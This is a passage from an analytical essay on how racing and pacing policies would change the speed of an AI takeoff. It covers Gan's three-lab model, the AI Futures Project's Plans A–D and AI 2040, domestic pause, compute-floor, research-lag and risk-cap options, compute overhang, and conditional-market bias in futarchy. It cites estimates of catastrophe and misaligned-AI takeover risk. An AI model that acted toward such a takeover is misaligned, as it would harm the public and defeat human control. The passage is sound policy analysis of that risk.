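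A commercial prize for market leadership keeps the labs from slowing. Each of the three labs also has its own stake, which it keeps if no catastrophe happens, and the prize is worth as much as the three stakes combined. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together. Labs also prefer to collect their money sooner, at a discount rate of 3% a year.

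A catastrophe at any one lab would wipe out all three labs' stakes. A lab that speeds up therefore puts all three at risk but considers only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality, by analogy with a factory that suffers only part of the harm from its smoke. The lab that arrives earlier, however, gets all the benefit of speed.

Combining these gives a hurdle, the least hazard reduction for which a racing lab will accept another month of delay:

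hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

There are N = 3 labs here, and the monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and is 0.075 per month. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π, is one half. These values give a hurdle of 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so no lab loses ground to a rival by delaying. The industry also counts the whole hazard, and the hurdle falls to the discount rate of 0.25%.

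The benefit of another month's delay shrinks as the labs slow down, and they stop slowing when that benefit falls to the minimum they require. Racing labs stop at a research share of 50%, while labs under a common rule continue down to 0.06%.

Danger restrains the racers at least a little in this model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't restrain them at all, because the advantage of coming first outweighs a shared loss of any size. Gan's labs behave in nearly the same way when the contest is decisive enough. Doubling κ raises their research share to 95%, the most they can devote to research while keeping 5% for safety.

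### Racing against a common rule

Gan's results for different kinds of competition are these:

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
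| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row best serves the labs' joint interests, not the public's. Gan leaves out customers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A rule that took them into account might well set a slower pace. It would have to bind every lab, since one lab that slowed alone would achieve only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

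Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points over the common rule. Awarding the prize to a lab at random would remove 63 of those points, so by this measure the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. But its share depends on the order of removal. If each lab first had to count all of the hazard that its own research adds, while the contest continued, research would fall to 3.1% and the probability of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

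Its share is smaller if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which was the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

| Share of the racing–common rule gap due to the contest | Full-speed probability 75% | Full-speed probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
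| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than commercial rivalry. The common rule is also less drastic, with a research share of 0.72% and a takeoff of about 48 months by the arrival formula. The 69-month figure therefore depends on the view that full-speed AI is very dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate but accepts the rest of the model should still expect a common rule to more than double the length of takeoff.

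Secrecy makes a head start possible. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added to the shared frontier. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Real publication would fall short of this, because companies release findings late, keep some to themselves and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model, information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in that model learn only how strong their rivals are, whereas Gan's labs share the technology itself.

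### How much rests on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals. The group said it was "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would settle on a 50% research share, so the model can't be evidence that a race would last 18 months. It shows how competitive the labs would have to be for that to happen, and how slowly the same labs would go without the competition.

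The 50% research share is also an assumption, and possibly a low one. In the paper on allocation, Gan reports that at least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's 2026 accounts. The model's research and safety shares add up to only 55%. A higher research share would not change the effect of halving it, because the arrival formula uses only the ratio of the old share to the new one. A lab that cut its research share from 70% to 35% would also finish 4.1 months later, if its full-speed takeoff took 18 months.

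A more serious problem is that computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over a 69-month takeoff it would grow about 2,900-fold, though almost none of it would go into better models. Investors might pay for some of that growth to serve customers, but it is hard to believe they would pay for all of it. Slower growth would make the common rule's takeoff longer. If computing power didn't grow at all, a research share of 0.06% would stretch an 18-month takeoff to more than 40 years. The model therefore probably understates how much a very low research share would slow AI. It also leaves out how a slowdown would affect spending on chips, which developers also choose.

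Gan also fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power. When Gan instead requires every lab to devote 25% to safety, racing labs put all the remaining 75% into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The takeoff shortens to just under 16 months, according to the arrival formula. Labs in the model readily give up customers because their payoff excludes customer income during the takeoff. Real companies need that income to pay for chips, which should restrain them somewhat.

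Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess that a well-run regulatory regime could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The takeoff under the common rule is sensitive to this estimate. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the research share under the rule would be 0.22% and the takeoff would last about 58 months. If it were twice as productive, the takeoff would last about 40 months. If it were a quarter less productive, racing labs would go to the 95% limit.

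When the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, as some plausible takeoffs are, no value of κ in the model makes a 50% research share a stable choice. A shorter takeoff spreads the same 75% chance of catastrophe over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and moving faster avoids more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either nearly stopping or racing as fast as possible.

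The fit fails within the range that forecasters consider likely. Gan notes that the AI Futures Model's published medians for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. In its November forecast, the group behind the model gave roughly even odds of TED-AI before 2028. If no company had an Automated Coder when that forecast was published, TED-AI before 2028 would mean a takeoff of less than 14 months. The fit also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, but they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be somewhat higher.

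Gan handles short takeoffs by keeping κ at the value fitted to 18 months and letting the labs choose whatever share they like. The labs then race harder when the technology allows a fast takeoff and ease off when it doesn't:

| Takeoff if labs spend 50% on research | Takeoff when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7.0 months | 63 months |
| 12 months | 9.4 months | 65 months |
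| 18 months | 18.0 months | 69 months |
| 24 months | 26.0 months | 74 months |
| 36 months | 39.2 months | 84 months |

The last row is the slow case that Gan examines most closely. If κ is refitted so that labs again choose 50%, racing takes 36 months by construction, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and the common rule still takes 84 months, with a 4% probability. Removing the contest first closes 65 of the 71 percentage points between them. By the arrival formula, halving the research share delays arrival by about 5.4 months, a little more than in the 18-month case.

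Across the table's rows, the length of takeoff varies more than fivefold under racing but by only a third under the common rule. Under racing, it depends mainly on how fast the technology can advance, while under the common rule it depends more on how long safety research takes. This pattern is partly due to the calibration, since Gan assumes the same 75% danger at full speed in every row. A planner who thought slow takeoffs were much safer would expect a less strict common rule in them, which would make the bottom figure in the right-hand column smaller.

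## How much would pacing policies change a takeoff forecast?

Gan's common rule applies to three labs that all obey it, but governments would have to choose among policies that rivals might ignore. A forecaster can treat each policy as a separate input, and the AI Futures Project has described several in enough detail to try this.

### Plans A to D

The group sorts possible futures into four plans. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, explained what each one assumes:

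| Plan | Governments | Companies | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "ten year takeoff" | The US and China sign an agreement that each can verify | They train only what the agreement allows | Takeoff lasts about a decade |
| B, "burn the lead" | The US is committed but has no strong agreement with China, and sabotages projects that won't cooperate | Willing projects coordinate | The US builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on alignment research |
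| C, "slowdown" | The US is barely involved | The leaders worry somewhat about alignment and gather as much computing power as they can | The leaders hurry first to buy time for alignment later |
| D, "race" | Very limited oversight at most | The leading company is unconcerned, though a handful of its employees work on the risks | Nobody slows down |

At the time of writing, Marsh judged C or D most likely and A least likely, although he thought A much the safest.

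The group's race-conditional forecasts describe Plan D. They may also fit Plan C if the leading company spends only a few weeks on alignment, but not if it spends a year. If Marsh is right about which plans are likely, the unconditional forecast is close to the race-conditional one only if the slowdown in Plan C is short.

### *AI 2040* and its two dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which Plan A succeeds and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, it would have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it thinks the scenario is plausible enough to aim for. Its forecast for a world without such action is therefore 2030.

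In the Plan A scenario, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), AI dominates the 2028 American election and the new administration acts in 2029. The two countries take joint control of the chip supply, audit every data centre and share their research. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide.

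The deal bans the rapid intelligence explosions that automated AI research might cause. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, progress then continues "at a more historic pace". Most of that progress comes from adding computing power, because the deal holds back better algorithms. Capabilities rise to about the level of top human experts, and people then have years to work with such systems before anyone builds stronger ones.

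The length of that stage depends on technical guesses about containment and alignment. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's defenders explains that it assumes companies can safely contain AI up to about the top-expert level and researchers then solve alignment within a couple of years. The scenario takes more years if alignment takes longer, and the pause has to come at a lower level of capability if containment fails sooner.

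The world would still change very fast in this scenario. A footnote has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. IFP, a Washington think tank, distinguishes pacing from slowness more sharply. It defines pacing as a set of if-then rules under which developers move resources away from a research activity once it crosses a threshold for severe risk. Capabilities might still improve much faster under such rules than they do today, so a forecaster can infer little about speed just from knowing that a pacing policy is in place.

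The 2040 date also assumes that governments keep the deal after signing it. In a reply to a reader of Mowshowitz's post, a member of the project gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach TED-AI undetected by then. Depending on how far these overlap, the chance that the deal holds and nobody cheats successfully is between 40% and 50%. A forecast that assumed only that governments sign the deal would have to include the roughly even chance of failure.

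The 2030 date was soon outdated. By November the same group expected SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed down, and gave roughly even odds of TED-AI before 2028. Neither milestone is the scenario's superintelligence, so the dates aren't exactly comparable. But if the November forecast is right, AI could outdo the top experts before the 2028 election, and a president who acted in 2029 would be too late to slow that part of the takeoff.

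### Four ways to pace one country

A president could act without waiting for China. In August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had asked for help with pacing, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for domestic regulation:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including the ones they use internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers.
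- **Compute floors.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities.
- **A lag on research models.** Companies may only use AI for AI research if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A risk cap.** Third-party assessors with an employee's access estimate the existential risk that each company is running, and the government sets a maximum.

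The group would begin with a pause, move to either the floors or the lag, and adopt the risk cap once assessors were ready. It wants companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from capabilities work. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. The group still assumes that safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the floors leave an effective research share of 10%.

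Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff can give a rough idea of the delays. The figures below are calculated from his equations and assume that each policy begins at AC and that the lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months.

| Policy | First half of the climb | Second half | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 12-month pause, then full speed | 21.1 months, including the pause | 2.1 months | 23.2 months |
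| Floors, with an effective research share of 10% | 24.5 months | 3.7 months | 28.2 months |
| Research models at least nine months old | 19.6 months | 6.0 months | 25.6 months |

The floors add the most time overall but less than a month to the second half of the climb, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. The lag adds less time overall but about three months to that half. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's account, in which a constant research share adds time mostly at low capability levels, while the lag allows faster progress early and slower progress later. The lag has this effect because an old model is a much greater handicap when models are improving quickly. For the same reason, it would barely slow companies down if AI turned out to contribute little to AI research, so the group thinks sceptics of a fast takeoff might accept it.

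A risk cap puts nearly all the delay at the dangerous end. Gan sets the cap so that it adds a year of delay in total, and at full speed the lab would not reach the cap until month 13, about a third of the way up the index. The group prefers the cap for this reason, and because it rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for going slower. But the cap depends on assessors who are competent and hard to pressure. It is also the easiest of the four policies for a government to abuse, since an assessor's judgement is harder to check than a company's use of chips.

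The group's example cap is a 1% risk per month for each company. Three companies that each ran that risk would reach a total of about 42% in 18 months, close to the 40% that the group hopes for. If regulation stretched the takeoff by a year, to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and the cap would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep it at 40%.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models. Domestic pacing can therefore gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades. The group also notes that pacing that starts before AC would delay AC by more than it would lengthen takeoff.

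### The compute overhang objection

After the 12-month pause in the table, the lab has four times as many chips and works at twice the pace. It finishes in 11 months instead of 18, and it passes through the second half of the climb faster than a lab that never paused. The cause is a compute overhang, computing power that accumulates while development is held back and speeds progress once it resumes. With a three-year pause, the remaining takeoff would last under four months. The paused lab still arrives later than it would have without a pause, so the objection concerns the speed of takeoff, not the date of arrival.

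The AI Futures Project calls the idle chips "dry tinder" and accepts that they could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. The problem is worse for longer agreements. Plan S, one of the scenario's alternatives, is a full shutdown of AI development during which chip factories may still expand slowly under regulation. A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks this is a mistake, because decades of factory growth and research into better chips would leave the world with far more computing power when the shutdown ends. The takeoff that follows could then be so fast that the shutdown does more harm than good.

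That argument and Gan's model both make the questionable assumption that chip production keeps growing when developers can't use the chips for frontier training. If computing power grew by 41% during the year-long pause instead of quadrupling, the remaining takeoff would last about 16 months, and the overhang would be small.

It also assumes that extra chips can make up for research not done during the pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on computing power. In its model, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to computing power. On this view, stockpiled chips and limits on chip production would both matter a great deal. If better algorithms came mainly from new ideas, stockpiled chips would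 matter less, but researchers might keep finding ideas during the pause and use them all when it ended.

*AI 2040* has this second kind of exposure because the deal suppresses algorithmic progress while the stock of chips grows. One participant in the discussion doubted that a better algorithm would matter without more hardware, then withdrew the objection after noticing that the hardware would already exist.

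The paper's main reply to the stockpiling problem is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed. Neither country could then count on keeping its stockpile for a race. The paper argues that stockpiling matters less under domestic pacing, which would not last long enough for many chips to accumulate.

Others would rather have fewer chips. The commenter who criticized Plan S would cut factory capacity and ban research into more efficient chips. Another proposes dismantling the whole supply chain, including the machines that make the most advanced chips and the teams who know how to build them. He estimates that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years even if every country tried, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

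One of the scenario's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make cheating more valuable. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world without other chips, but would give little advantage in a world full of them. His critic replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that chips wear out after about five years. They disagree about which pause would be safest to end, and neither shows that pausing is worse than racing.

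Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead suggests letting the lab keep its chips but limiting how it uses them after the wait. A lab that has waited a year needs an eighth of its computing power to repeat the full-speed path, so a regulator could limit it to that share. That would cancel the overhang and free the rest of the computing power for safety research.

### When delay lowers risk

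Whether a delay lowers risk in Gan's model depends on when it happens. At AC, the benefit of learning far outweighs the risk of longer exposure. Gan calibrates the model using a 12-month pause in which computing power stays constant. The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first AI model is not very dangerous, while the year of research cuts the hazard of everything afterwards from 1.386 to 0.493.

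By arithmetic from the same equations, a brief pause lowers risk only if it begins early enough. The cutoff is about month 15 of the 18 if all the chips go to customers, or about month 17 if the chips from capability research go to safety research. After that, the model in use is so dangerous, and TED-AI is so close, that finishing quickly is safer than waiting. This assumes, as Gan does, that the danger ends when TED-AI arrives. Someone who expects more danger afterwards would accept a pause that starts later.

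Labs' activities during the pause matter more than the overhang. Suppose a lab pauses for a year at AC, its computing power grows fourfold, and it then resumes at full speed. Under the same equations, the probability of catastrophe is about 70% if all the chips served customers during the pause, hardly better than the 75% without a pause. It is about 20% if the chips from capability research went to safety research instead. The AI Futures Project's first option, a pause with every chip serving customers, is the weaker of the two, but it is much easier to enforce. The group regards it as a stopgap and says it would be desirable to add a safety minimum if regulators could tell safety research from capabilities research.

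These figures rest on a guess about how productive safety research is. Gan considers a regulator who promises both a cap on monthly risk and a maximum delay without knowing that productivity. In his scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap if nobody did any safety research. Bringing it under the cap requires 5.8 halvings, and each takes at least 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety. The total is at least 17.2 months. A year's delay allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both promises.

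If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would exceed 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises. His proposed rule is to spend a year entirely on safety and then repeat the full-speed path. It works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. At exactly that productivity, the rule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

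A forecaster who reports the effect of pacing therefore has to separate uncertainty about the delay from uncertainty about the risk. Compute floors fix the delay but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk cap fixes the risk and makes the length of the takeoff depend on how fast researchers learn.

### Could governments carry out Plan A?

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize drafts of *AI 2040*, published his remaining objections as *Selective Optimism*. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell which parts its authors want, which they merely tolerate and which they included to be realistic. His main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040, which he would prefer to be much slower. He advised them to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress on alignment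 and what voters want.

Ngo also disputes the premise that the US and China will race unless a verified treaty stops them. He expects AI to cause enough domestic political trouble to make both governments cautious well before superintelligence. Treating the race as the default could make it more likely by making trust look naive. He would put more weight on domestic regulation, which could later support a treaty.

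According to Mowshowitz, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, replied that policymakers already think and talk in terms of a race with China, and pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz agrees that ignoring the two countries' distrust would make readers dismiss the scenario. He also says the authors would like a slower handover. On the plan's low odds, he argues that any path to a good outcome involves several unlikely events, and that during Covid governments did things that had seemed impossible two months earlier.

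Agreeing on the terms of a deal may be harder than agreeing on the principle. Yishan, another critic cited by Mowshowitz, thinks that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign an agreement that preserved an American lead. Mowshowitz concedes that there may be no terms both sides would accept, unless desperation changes their minds. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has plenty of detail about making computing power visible to governments but no real procedure for making decisions under the deal. Without such a procedure, it is hard to forecast the pace the deal would allow.

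One sceptic of the plan's controls on algorithms doubts that regulators could use them to slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. He imagines an understaffed American regulator trying to find out whether an Indian company has published enough about a new training method. By the time diplomats meet, other companies have copied it. He would trust regulators more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. Compulsory publication was itself supposed to discourage companies from investing in algorithms, since rivals could use the results for free. But Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, after an interviewer argued that the chance to publish attracts researchers.

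Ngo's last objection is to the forecast of what happens without a deal. AI's measured abilities have risen far faster than its effects on the world, and he expects the AI industry to gain power gradually over 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that AI is already speeding up AI research inside companies, which is probably the most important effect it could have. If Ngo is right, takeoff would be slow in any case, and a deal meant to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would delay it by much less than ten years.

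## Does a forecast conditional on a slowdown show what a slowdown would do?

The delays calculated for pauses and compute floors came from equations in which someone sets the policy by hand. Forecasters who rely on judgement or bets answer a different question when an official asks how long takeoff would last if there is a slowdown. They average over the worlds in which slowdowns happen, and those worlds may be unusual. Governments might act only after a frightening incident, or only once progress has become alarmingly fast. Either circumstance would be evidence about the length of takeoff, regardless of the slowdown's own effect.

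Statisticians write the two quantities differently. If T is the length of takeoff, P(T given slowdown) is the probability of each length once one learns that a slowdown happened. P(T given do(slowdown)) is the probability of each length if someone causes a slowdown and everything before it stays the same. The same distinction matters in medicine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself lowers the risk only a little.

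### Two invented worlds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world is either fast or calm, with equal probability, and that a slowdown adds two years to takeoff in both:

| | Fast world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% |
| Takeoff without a slowdown | 1 year | 4 years |
| Takeoff with a slowdown | 3 years | 6 years |

Slowdowns happen 30% of the time, and five in six of them happen in the fast world. Someone who learns of a slowdown should expect a takeoff of (5/6 × 3) + (1/6 × 6) = 3.5 years. Someone who learns that there was none should give the fast world a 36% chance and expect about 2.9 years. Both forecasts are correct, but they differ by only 0.6 years, while a slowdown adds two years in either world.

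If someone imposes a slowdown without knowing whether the world is fast or slow, the odds stay at 50:50. The expected takeoff is then 4.5 years with a slowdown and 2.5 without, a gap of the full two years. The conditional forecast is a poor guide to policy because it weights each world by its probability given that a slowdown happens, and slowdowns happen mostly in fast worlds. A minister who thought a slowdown worthwhile if it lengthened takeoff by at least one year would reject it because the conditional forecast shows a gap of only 0.6 years.

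Raising the chance of a slowdown in the fast world from 50% to 90% makes the distortion worse. The conditional forecasts become 3.3 years with a slowdown and 3.7 without, so slowdowns appear to shorten takeoff.

The bias can also run the other way. If the chance of a slowdown stays at 50% in the fast world but rises from 10% to 90% in the calm world, perhaps because legislatures take years to pass laws and only the calm world gives them enough time, the forecasts become 4.9 years with a slowdown and 1.5 without. That gap of 3.4 years overstates the slowdown's effect by more than a year. A fast takeoff may alarm governments into wanting a slowdown, but it also leaves them less time to arrange one, so it is hard to say in advance which way a real forecast is biased.

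A race-conditional forecast can be read in the same two ways. In the original example, takeoff lasts 2.9 years if we learn that nobody slowed down and 2.5 years if we assume that nobody can. In August, the AI Futures Project conditioned its forecast on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which sounds like the second reading. In November, it used the wording "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which could mean either.

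A condition is also evidence about other things. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares fast and slow takeoffs that both begin with the full automation of science in 2028, but acknowledges in a footnote that a slower takeoff probably starts later. A forecaster who learns that a slowdown happened may similarly revise her view of when AC arrived, which company was ahead and how dangerous the models were.

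### Conditional prediction markets

People have argued about this problem for years because of futarchy, a system of government by prediction market invented by the economist Robin Hanson. A legislature would define a measure of welfare, and prediction markets would be used to estimate which policies raise it. This requires conditional markets, which refund all bets unless a stated event happens. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives an example in which traders might exchange tickets that pay $1 if a government moves its troops for tickets that pay $1 if it moves them and war follows. The exchange rate gives the probability of war if the troops move. A matching market gives the probability if they stay, and the government compares the two.

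A similar pair of markets could forecast the length of takeoff with and without a treaty. Traders who knew every figure in the two-world table, but not which world they were in, would forecast 3.5 years with a treaty and 2.9 without. A government that compared the prices would make the same mistake as the minister.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, argued that conditional market prices could lead a futarchy to a wrong decision. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) imagines a market in which carbon emissions are more likely to rise if countries sign a climate treaty than if they don't. The treaty might be harmful, or rising emissions might have frightened voters into demanding it. Similarly, a treaty to slow AI could look useless in a conditional forecast if countries are more likely to sign it when AI is advancing quickly.

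Traders can also treat a decision as evidence about the people who made it. In a 2022 play-money market, the implied chance of a nuclear launch was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected the zone to lead to air clashes, but they may also have thought that leaders bold enough to declare it would take other risks. If a market covers a decision due next month and an outcome years away, the outcome can't have caused the decision, but traders can still treat the decision as a sign of the leaders' temperament.

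Hanson accepts that the bias exists and says he has discussed it since 1999. He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. His remedies are to let the market make the decision or let people with inside knowledge trade, and to set a clear time for the decision. He also thinks the bias is rarely serious.

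### Asking just before the decision

Dynomight objects that handing the decision to the market does not help by itself. Suppose a market will choose which of two coins to flip, and a ticket on the chosen coin pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If someone finds out before the close that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will choose A, and B's buyers will get their money back, so a ticket on B is worth nearly $1.

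Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed B's nature 24 hours before the close. Before that, traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but by the close the prices were right. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that acting on the earlier kind of price would be a mistake, but he attributes the error to information arriving after traders set the price and before someone decides. When nobody knows in advance when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

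This works in the two-world example. If the government knows no more than the traders when it decides, they learn nothing new from its choice. If nobody could tell the worlds apart, traders would expect 4.5 years with a slowdown and 2.5 without. If everybody knew that the world was fast, they would expect three years and one year. The difference is two years in both cases. But a government deciding whether to slow AI would probably have classified briefings and unpublished results from the labs, so the remedy depends on officials and lab staff trading on what they know or publishing it.

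*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision and everyone is rational. Its main example is a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slight economic harm. Traders might think the market would approve such waste only if other traders expected a boom. Bets conditional on approval would then be worth more, and the bull would be approved. A useful bailout could be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. A slowdown is more like the bailout. If its approval suggested that somebody knew of a danger, traders would expect bad outcomes after it, however much it helped.

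The essay's model assumes that approval is more likely in good times than in bad, or the reverse, rather than deriving this from how people trade. When the closing price alone decides and everyone can see it, traders learn nothing new from approval, so Hanson's timing seems to answer the objection for the option about to win. It does less for an option about to lose. A commenter on Dynomight's essay imagines a market in cancer treatments that includes amputating the left leg, which is the best choice only if certain scans show a particular result. Traders can safely bid up its price because they get their money back unless the scans show that result. Conditional markets may therefore rank the leading options correctly but misprice the unlikely ones, which in most years would include a worldwide halt to AI development.

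There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. Features whose market price was below its starting level never reached the required level of customer interest, which traders had not anticipated. The essay suggests that selection may be the cause, since a trader could reason that any feature Ford tested must have some merit. But Ford also never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, so the case is only weak evidence of selection.

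### Randomising the decision

Forecasters paid for accuracy may also have reason to lie when their forecasts affect the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Its current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The company pays her for improving the forecast of whichever option it builds. If she is honest, it builds wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve that forecast. If she says that wind is hopeless, it builds solar, and she profits from her correction. A forecaster with new knowledge about unrestrained takeoffs could gain in the same way by making a slowdown sound worse than she thinks it would be.

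Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters are best rewarded for honest forecasts of every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, according to the summary of this research in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a decision-maker can reliably learn only how good the recommended action would be. A planner who always followed the forecasters' advice therefore couldn't count on an honest forecast of takeoff speed under the policy she rejected.

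*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings would hold up, in which each study might have a flat 5% chance of a repeat and winning bets would pay 20 times as much to compensate. Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt, which he expects to cost less than adopting changes at random. Much depends on which bets then count. By arithmetic from the two-world example, the prices would be:

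| Which decisions are random, and which bets count | With a slowdown | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None random | 3.5 years | 2.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Coin flips settle 5% of decisions; all bets count | 3.6 years | 2.9 years | 0.7 years |
| Government randomly rejects 5% of slowdowns; all bets count | 3.5 years | 2.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Same, but "no slowdown" bets count only after a random rejection | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
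| Coin flips settle 5% of decisions; only those bets count | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |

Making a few decisions at random barely helps if bets on the other decisions still count, as *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* also finds. The method recovers the two years only when traders know that their bets depend on the random draw.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act one would most like to learn one had chosen) proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and deciding the rest at random. Because nearly all bets would be cancelled, a sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would have to offer $10 million. The sponsor would pay out only once in a thousand times, so by the post's estimate an insurer could provide the money for about $10,010. Commenters replied that traders would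 still tie up their capital for almost no return.

Rare payouts also make manipulation cheap. The essay on futarchy's parasitism describes a contractor that bids up the price of its own success. In the example, 1% of decisions are random, and officials otherwise follow the market 80% of the time. The contractor would win the job 79% of the time but risk its money only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to commit nearly 160 times the contract's value. An AI company with billions at stake in a slowdown would have a similar incentive. Defenders of the 99.9% scheme answer that larger subsidies also increase the reward for correcting a false price.

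Takeoff happens once, and no government is likely to decide at random whether to restrain its AI companies. Dynomight, who recommends occasional randomisation for ordinary policy, hopes NATO never uses it to decide on a no-fly zone. A planner also can't make others randomise their decisions, so a market could not use this method to show what would happen if China paused. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids random decisions by paying forecasters to predict a related signal that the decision-maker already holds, so she can always choose the best option. For takeoff, the signal would have to be closely tied to how AI responds to a slowdown, and it is unclear what that could be.

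### Setting the policy in a model

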